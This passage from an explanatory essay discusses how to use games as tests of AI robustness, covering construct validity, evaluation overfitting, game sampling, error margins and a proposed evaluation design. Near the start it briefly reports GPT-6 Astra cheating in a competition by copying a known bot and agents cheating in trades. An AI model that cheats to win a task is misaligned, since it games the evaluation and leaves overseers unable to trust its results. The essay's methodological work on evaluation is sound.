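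Organisers can reduce the problem by blocking internet access and comparing each entry with known bots. Saving earlier versions lets them undo a change, as McPheeters did, but restoring the code may not be enough if the model retains what it read.

McPheeters said that Astra had become frustrated with its losses, but Astra's actions alone don't show why it cheated by copying the bot.

### From stories to rates

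One well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible. To estimate how often it happens, researchers also need to know how many times it could have happened. Suppose the agents on a server make 100,000 trades, and an article describes four in which they cheated. Readers couldn't tell from those four cases whether the agents cheated in 100 trades or 50,000. Publishing a complete record of trades would let researchers estimate the rate.

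A complete record still wouldn't make the comparison between models fair. On a public server, the owners choose each agent's model, instructions and budget, so a difference between Grok and Claude agents may come from their owners' choices. The harness can matter more than the model, as it did in ARC-AGI-3. Arena had a similar problem with its human players, who decided whether to enter, when to quit and whether to come back with a strategy that had worked.

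Researchers can get better evidence by repeating an open-ended game under controlled conditions. CrucibleBench's *Old Worlds for New Agents* describes 650 runs by 13 models in a text-based world where characters remember how the player treats them. In one run, GPT-5.4 returned a lost ring to the captain of the guard and earned a recommendation by turn 14 of 50. The runs cost about $100 in total. With an average of 50 runs per model, the margin of error for a success rate is at most about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to detect large differences. But the characters are part of the program, so they are less likely than other AI agents to surprise a player with a new kind of scam.

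*Kaggle Game Arena*, the platform behind the ranking by Plomecka and colleagues, lets models play each other in scheduled matches. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced it in August 2025 with a chess tournament. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) introduced poker and Werewolf, a game in which players talk to work out who is secretly a werewolf. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings in all three games at the time, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*.

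Those rankings show who won, but they don't reveal a new kind of failure, as the ten-game streak in Arena did. The conversations in Werewolf might reveal more. Researchers could give every model the same roles in the same number of games and count how often each one believes a liar. This would help test whether Claude models are more trusting than others, as the RuneScape stories suggest.

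## Whether one game can serve as a general test

The designer of Prisoners Four argues that a single board game could show where people can safely rely on AI. Readers might draw nearly as broad conclusions from KataGo's losses and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. Each conclusion needs separate evidence that the result in the game reflects a quality of the system.

### What "this game measures robustness" means

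*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as how strongly a benchmark's score supports claims about the quality it is meant to measure. The paper gives robustness as an example of a quality too abstract to measure reliably without construct validity. Psychologists face the same problem with personality tests and have developed several ways to check a measure, most of which apply to games.

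A test has *content validity* if its tasks cover all the important parts of the quality it is meant to measure. Robustness includes coping with new opponents, positions, appearances, rules and goals, so a game that changes only the rules leaves most of it untested. A test has *predictive validity* if its results match what the system does later. For a game to have predictive validity, programs that cope with disruption in it should also cope with disruption in other games and in tasks outside games.

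A robustness test has *convergent validity* if its scores correlate with those of other robustness tests, and *discriminant validity* if they correlate less with scores on tests of anything else. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), these two criteria were the core of construct validity when psychologists first proposed it in 1955. Discriminant validity is a problem for games, because strong players usually win altered games too. A robustness test that ranks programs in the same order as their ordinary Elo ratings may only be measuring strength. KataGo shows that a program can be strong without being robust, since it is stronger than any human and still loses to a player that amateurs can beat.

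How much evidence a claim needs depends on how broad it is.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The program beats these adversaries | Enough matches against each one |
| The program is robust at this game | New adversaries, positions and rule changes |
| The program is robust at games | The same tests on a varied sample of games |
| The program is robust | Tests outside games as well |

A single game can support the claims in the top two rows. The objections to using one game as a general test are mostly about problems with using it to support the claims in the other two.

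### Developers can tune to the game

A developer who knows the test in advance can raise the score without building a better system. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues describe this problem in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. They use *evaluation overfitting* to mean that an algorithm does well in the evaluation but badly in the wider range of conditions the evaluation represents. Their extreme example is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A developer who knows the best policy can write it into the program, which then outscores any program that has to learn.

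A developer who tries hundreds of settings on the same public game will keep the ones that work there, so a system can become tuned to that game without anyone cheating. Fresh practice data doesn't prevent this, because all of it comes from the same game.

Specialising isn't always a fault. Whiteson and colleagues distinguish *fitting* a system to the conditions it is meant for from *overfitting* it to the test. A program that can only play Go may fit its purpose perfectly if the aim is to play Go, but it overfits if the aim is to play board games in general.

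Their remedy is to draw the test at random. An evaluator defines a set of environments Θ and a probability distribution μ over them, and scores a policy π by its average result:

J(π) = average of score(π, θ), with each θ drawn from Θ according to μ.

In one competition, programs had to hover a simulated helicopter in wind that changed from trial to trial, so developers could prepare for wind in general but not for the specific wind their programs would face.

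An evaluator can publish the distribution of test environments or keep it secret. Publishing it lets researchers compare programs years apart, but developers can tune their programs to it, which is harmful if the published conditions, such as wind, don't match real ones. Secrecy protects better against this tuning, but it requires a trusted third party, and the distribution must stay secret for as long as programs are being compared. Whiteson and colleagues also propose drawing a distribution at random, then drawing several environments from it. In games, an evaluator could first draw a type of rule change and then several games that contain it, so that a player could learn from one game what to expect in the next.

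Tuning can be hard to recognise from scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on data from that genre, although the Witness results don't show what data Anthropic used.

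Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the weak result could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but by less. The two positions are compatible, because training aimed at one genre could cause a large gain in that genre and smaller gains in related ones. Only results from many more unfamiliar games could show how quickly the gains shrink as games become less similar to that genre.

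### One game samples one kind of disturbance

Keeping a game secret doesn't help if it tests only one kind of change, because systems that handle one kind often fail at another. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' Monopoly program handled new layouts but not new kinds of object or action. The Atari programs that received a list of objects handled new colours but not most changes to how a game worked. The Monopoly program would have seemed robust if tested only on new layouts, as would the Atari programs if tested only on new colours.

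Prisoners Four's designer expects the objection that it is just one game. The designer replies that the important part is the mechanism that lets players undo each other's progress, not the game itself, and that designers could add this mechanism to chess, Go or any other strategic setting. The mechanism would then define a whole class of games.

This reply improves the claim by making it testable. Researchers could add the same rule to a dozen games and see whether programs that play the originals well fail in all of them. But the effect of a rule depends on the game. The relocations in Controlled Chaos Chess don't affect the ending of king and rook against king, whereas in Prisoners Four players can take pieces from anywhere in the cube on any turn. And a dozen games with the same added rule would still contain only one kind of disturbance.

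A better design tests several games, each under the same set of disturbances. If a program does badly at one game under every disturbance, it may just be weak at that game. If it does badly under one disturbance in every game, the disturbance is the likely cause. If it fails in only one combination, the cause is probably how that disturbance and that game interact, and the result shouldn't be generalised without further tests.

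The designer also suggests that real situations may undermine control in the same way, which would make the game relevant to AI safety. The resemblance is a reason to investigate, but confirming the suggestion would require finding a system that fails in the game and then fails for the same reason in one of those situations.

### Difficulty can look like fragility

A program may score badly on a strange game because it is fragile or because the game is hard. One way to separate these explanations is to see how much people's scores fall. If A and A′ are the AI's scores before and after a change, and H and H′ are people's, the AI's excess loss is

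(A − A′) − (H − H′).

Suppose an AI's score falls from 90 to 50 and people's scores fall from 60 to 45. The AI lost 40 points and people lost 15, so 25 points of the AI's loss need another explanation. This calculation works poorly near the ends of a scale, because a player who scores close to zero has little left to lose. Simplified games, such as the Atari variations with stationary cars, avoid some of this difficulty because people's scores should rise.

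The game may also require skills that the evaluator didn't intend to test. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required a particular output format, which can be difficult for a model to produce. They recommend testing such skills separately. For example, before asking a model for a chess move in an odd position, an evaluator could ask it to list the pieces and their squares. A model that fails has trouble reading the board, regardless of how well it understands chess.

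Comparing AI systems with one another isn't enough to judge a game, because they can share weaknesses. *CogGym* (2026), a collection of tests based on published psychology experiments, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to match or miss human answers on the same experiments. When every model does badly at a game, human results are needed to tell whether the game is hard or the models share a weakness. Games on which similar models get very different scores are more useful for diagnosing what is wrong with one of them.

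Noam Brown, who worked on poker programs before joining Meta, told VentureBeat in 2022 that a complicated game isn't necessarily hard for AI. The shooting game *Counter-Strike* involves teamwork, long-term planning and hidden information, but programs have beaten people at it since the 1990s with quick reactions and accurate aim. Brown thinks a good benchmark requires techniques that are harder for machines than for people, such as communication and fast adaptation. This is sensible advice for finding problems to work on, but an evaluator who picks games because AI is bad at them can't use the results to estimate how often AI fails at games in general.

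### Labels that claim too much

Researchers treat ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in pictures, and GLUE, a test of understanding language, as measures of general ability. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that the tasks in both reflect what was easy to collect more than any theory of vision or language. They compare such tests to a museum that Grover visits in a Sesame Street storybook. The museum claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, but its rooms hold an arbitrary selection, including a room for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

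They largely restrict their argument to tests made from datasets, but it also applies to games. Designers choose a game because it is popular, cheap to run or fun to invent, and may then describe it as a test of strategic reasoning. They might do this with a game about stacking pieces in a cube, even though no theory defines strategic reasoning as the ability to do that.

A single game can be defended as a test because every test has to be about something in particular. Raji and colleagues agree that such tests are useful but object to the way people describe them. A narrower label solves much of the problem. Anyone can check the claim "Wins 95% of games against the ring adversary at 4,096 visits", and readers won't mistake it for a claim about robots or chatbots.

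Benchmarks for language models often lack the evidence that a broad label would need. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 of them.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Includes a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Chooses at least some tasks at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
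| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions concerned qualities that people define differently or have no clear definition for. These percentages depend on judgement. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But the lower percentages are low enough that moderate disagreement wouldn't change the overall conclusion.

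Random selection matters because a convenient sample can hide a weakness. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good result doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. Games have a similar bias, since designers adjust the rules until people enjoy playing.

### What one failure can prove

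KataGo, a superhuman Go program, lost to the ring attack, and that one counterexample refutes the claim that every superhuman player is robust. No number of wins by other Go programs can restore the claim, although a narrower one, such as "most superhuman players are robust", might still be true.

The failure has to meet three conditions. Other people must be able to reproduce it, as human players did with KataGo's loss of ring-shaped groups. Researchers must set the standard for robustness before the test, or critics can always say that the losses don't count. The fault must also lie in the system, not the test. Critics could blame the test for KataGo's early passes, which lost games only under a particular way of scoring, but not for the lost groups.

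The failure also doesn't show that every superhuman player is fragile, or that a program with a different design would fail in the same way.

A success supports much less, because a fragile system can pass a test that doesn't touch its weakness. Suppose half of all systems are robust. In a certain game, 95% of the robust systems pass and so do 60% of the fragile ones, because the game disturbs them in a way they happen to tolerate. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a system is robust after each result:

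- After a pass, it is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.30) = 61%.
- After a failure, it is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.20) = 11%.

The pass raises the chance by 11 points, and the failure lowers it by 39. This imbalance depends on how many fragile systems pass the test. If the test caught 95% of them, a pass would raise the chance from 50% to 95%. A pass can therefore be strong evidence, but only when the evaluator has searched thoroughly for failures.

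### Is Go a favourable case?

Go arguably supports a wider conclusion even if it isn't typical, because it is an unusually favourable case for making a program robust. The game has exact rules, no luck and no hidden information. Programs can practise it without limit, and the best ones play far better than people. An attacker can only place stones or pass. If developers couldn't make a program robust under these conditions, even after studying the attack, they will probably have more trouble where the rules are vague, practice is limited and an attacker can type anything.

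This argument works only if Go is easier to *defend* than other settings, which doesn't follow from its being easier to practise. Go's rules and supply of practice games make it a favourable case, but its size leaves a lot to defend. Researchers have solved checkers, so a program that follows the solution can't lose to any adversary, but Go has far too many positions for that.

An opponent in Go also makes half the moves and can spend the whole game steering towards a position that the program misjudges. Many AI systems face no such opponent. A program that sorts photographs of crops may have to handle pictures taken in unusual weather or with a new camera, but nobody chooses those conditions to exploit its weaknesses.

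Mistakes are harder to repair in Go. Losing one large ring of stones can decide the game, and the program can't ask for advice or take back a move. In other settings, a system might recover from an error, refuse to act or hand the decision to a person. Some of these safeguards could fail, but the Go experiments didn't test them.

Finally, the argument assumes that other systems have weaknesses with a similar origin. Ring attacks work against several separately developed Go programs, which suggests a common cause in how such programs learn. Since self-play rarely produces rings, one would expect other programs trained through self-play to have gaps of their own. But language models learn largely from text that millions of people wrote, so they may have fewer gaps, more gaps, or gaps in different places.

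After Go, nobody should assume that a system is robust because it is very capable. The argument is sound as a warning against that assumption but weak as a forecast, because it doesn't show how often a different system will fail or how much the failures will matter. Researchers could test it by ranking several games beforehand by how favourable they are, then attacking an equally strong program in each, using the same share of each program's training compute. If the attacks worked better in the less favourable games, the argument would have some direct support.

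### Do game scores predict other abilities?

GPT-6 Astra's scores show that a model can play unfamiliar games almost perfectly and still usually fall short of human professionals on freelance projects. It scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of such games, when run with a harness that preserves its reasoning. It scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI's work on a real freelance project is at least as good as a human professional's. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the index, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

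The two tests could still be correlated despite the gap between 99.9% and 21%, because an easy test can rank models in the same order as a hard one. With the standard harness, Fable 5.2 also beat Astra on ARC-AGI-3. This is very weak evidence of a correlation, because two unrelated tests would rank two models in the same order half the time.

Model rankings do reverse from one kind of work to another. The table shows results from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

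| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable or Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 65.5% | 61.2% | 69.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 68.1% | 64.8% | 74.6% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 41.4% | 53.9% | 51.4% |

Gemini 4 Carbon came first among the 39 models that Plomecka and colleagues ranked on ten games. Someone who chose it for that reason would get the best of these three models for business workflows but the worst for programming and science. Some of the gaps are small enough to be noise, but the 12.5-point gap between Carbon and Astra on AutomationBench is less likely to be.

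Improvements are also uneven across tests. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the score rose by about 14 points on FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, and from 27.6% to 64.9% on RoboDojo, in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot. Astra beat Fable 5.1 by nine points at programming but by only two at controlling the robot.

Even a good ranking doesn't show whether a model is good enough for a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Similarly, in *CogGym*'s psychology experiments, the models' ranking was steadier than their overall performance, which remained far below the human ceiling.

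Measuring the correlation between the two tests precisely would take many models. If the observed correlation is 0.5 across ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9, so the true correlation could be strongly positive or slightly negative. With 39 models, the interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.7.

A high correlation could also be misleading. Newer models are better at almost everything, so a game score would correlate with coding, translation and chemistry in any sample that mixes old and new models. The *latent factor model*, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes as the simplest mathematical way to express convergent and discriminant validity, helps to separate these effects. In its basic form, the score of model i on test j is

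x_ij = λ_j θ_i + e_ij,

where θ_i is an underlying ability, λ_j (the *loading*) is how strongly the test reflects it, and e_ij is everything else. If all the quantities except e are on a standard scale and the errors are independent, two tests correlate at λ₁λ₂. Two games with loadings of 0.7 would correlate at 0.49, and about half of the variation in each would come from something other than the shared ability.

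To support a claim about robustness, researchers would have to show that scores on altered games, against new opponents and in unusual positions share a common factor separate from general ability. The comparisons above concern how well models perform, so they can't show whether such a factor exists.

Research on transfer also doesn't show that a player that withstands disruption in one game will withstand it anywhere else, though it does give good reasons to use games in research. Luo and colleagues distinguish reusing a learning method from reusing a trained player. DreamerV3 is a method that handles more than 150 tasks with one configuration but trains a separate model for each. Newer systems such as NitroGen and SIMA 2 apply what they have learned in one commercial game to another. VentureBeat reports that researchers used Go-Explore, a method developed on Atari games, to improve the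 training of a real robotic arm, and that another group reported transferring skills from the game *Doom* to a real robot.

### Testing consistency without a game

Evaluators can study some kinds of robustness with simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The paper compares scores on single answers with a stricter score that requires consistent success across repeated attempts and variants.

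The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter score. Across all 18 models, the gap between being right at least once and being right consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Some of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. So for the best models, the stricter score mostly makes rare errors easier to see. That is still useful, because someone who relies on a model for many small tasks will eventually encounter those errors.

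People can easily answer the exam's questions, so a model's wrong answers are harder to blame on difficulty than its mistakes in most games. The exam also covers 20 kinds of task, while a game usually covers one. But no opponent reacts to the model's answers, and an early mistake doesn't affect later questions, so the exam couldn't have revealed a weakness like KataGo's. The researchers chose prompts on which a failure would be surprising, so the error rates don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

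In its tests, problems with visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these problems than with text. A model that loses a game shown as a picture may have misread the picture. Designers could test the same game as text and as images to see how much of the loss comes from poor vision.

### How many games are enough?

Suppose a system's average score across all the games of interest is 60, but its scores on individual games vary around that average with a standard deviation of 20 points. If evaluators draw n games at random, the 95% margin of error for the average is roughly

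1.96 × 20 / √n.

| Games | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39 points |
| 4 | 20 points |
| 16 | 10 points |
| 64 | 5 points |

With a single game, the average could therefore be anywhere between about 20 and 100. The figure of 20 points is an illustration. Evaluators would have to estimate the real figure from several games, because one game can't provide any estimate of it.

Playing the same game more often doesn't solve the problem. If each match is a win worth 100 points or a loss worth nothing, the result of one match has a standard deviation of up to 50. For G games with m matches each, the margin is

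1.96 × √(20²/G + 50²/(Gm)).

The margin is still 39 points with 10,000 matches of one game, but it is 11 points with 25 matches of each of sixteen games, 400 in all. The 10,000 matches would cost $95,000 and the 400 would cost $3,800 at $9.50 a match, the average price in the ranking by Plomecka and colleagues.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found a similar limit in benchmarks where a language model judges the answers. Adding questions doesn't remove the error that comes from a particular judge. On three of the four benchmarks studied, two judges with 30 questions gave more reliable results than one judge could with any number of questions.

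The games also have to differ from one another. Suppose the sixteen games are four groups of four close relatives, and scores within a group correlate at 0.5. They provide only as much information as 6.4 independent games, and the margin grows from 10 points to 15. Sixteen variants of chess would be an even worse sample of games in general.

Comparing two models takes fewer games when both play the same ones, because a hard game usually lowers both scores. If the models' scores correlate at 0.8 across games, sixteen games are enough to estimate the difference between their averages to within about 6 points.

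All of these figures concern the average, which can hide the failures that a stress test is meant to find. If a weakness appears in one game out of ten, one randomly chosen game has a 10% chance of exposing it. Sixteen games have an 81% chance, and 29 are needed for a chance of at least 95%.

### A sounder design

Evaluators who want to make a claim about robustness across games could combine these methods as follows.

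1. They write down the claim before testing, including the kinds of game and disturbance it covers and the result that would refute it.
2. They choose four families of games that require different skills, such as board games without luck, card games with hidden hands, real-time video games and bargaining games. From a long list for each family, they draw four games at random.
3. They test each game in its original form and with three changes, for example to its appearance, its starting position and its rules. At least one change should make the game easier for people. Developers see examples of each kind of change but not the versions in the test.
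4. People play the original and altered games with the same instructions and number of practice games as the AI. A comparison group plays only the original.
5. Developers freeze the system, and only then does a separate team train several new adversaries against it, reporting every attempt and the compute it used.
6. Evaluators run every system with the same standard harness and again with the settings its developer recommends. They publish what each harness remembers, which tools it provides, how much reasoning it allows and what it costs.

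With 25 matches of each version, each system would play 1,600 ordinary matches, costing about $15,200 at the same price as before. The adversaries would cost much more, so evaluators might be able to afford to attack only one game from each family, which they should choose at random.

Evaluators should publish the result for every game and version, along with the average and its margin of error. Twenty-five matches leave a margin of up to 20 points for any single version, so evaluators should retest the worst cases in new matches before reporting them as failures.

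To support a claim about robustness beyond games, evaluators also have to test the same systems on other tasks that are disrupted, such as freelance projects in which the client changes the instructions halfway through. They could then check whether the systems whose performance fell least in the altered games also had the smallest drops on these tasks.
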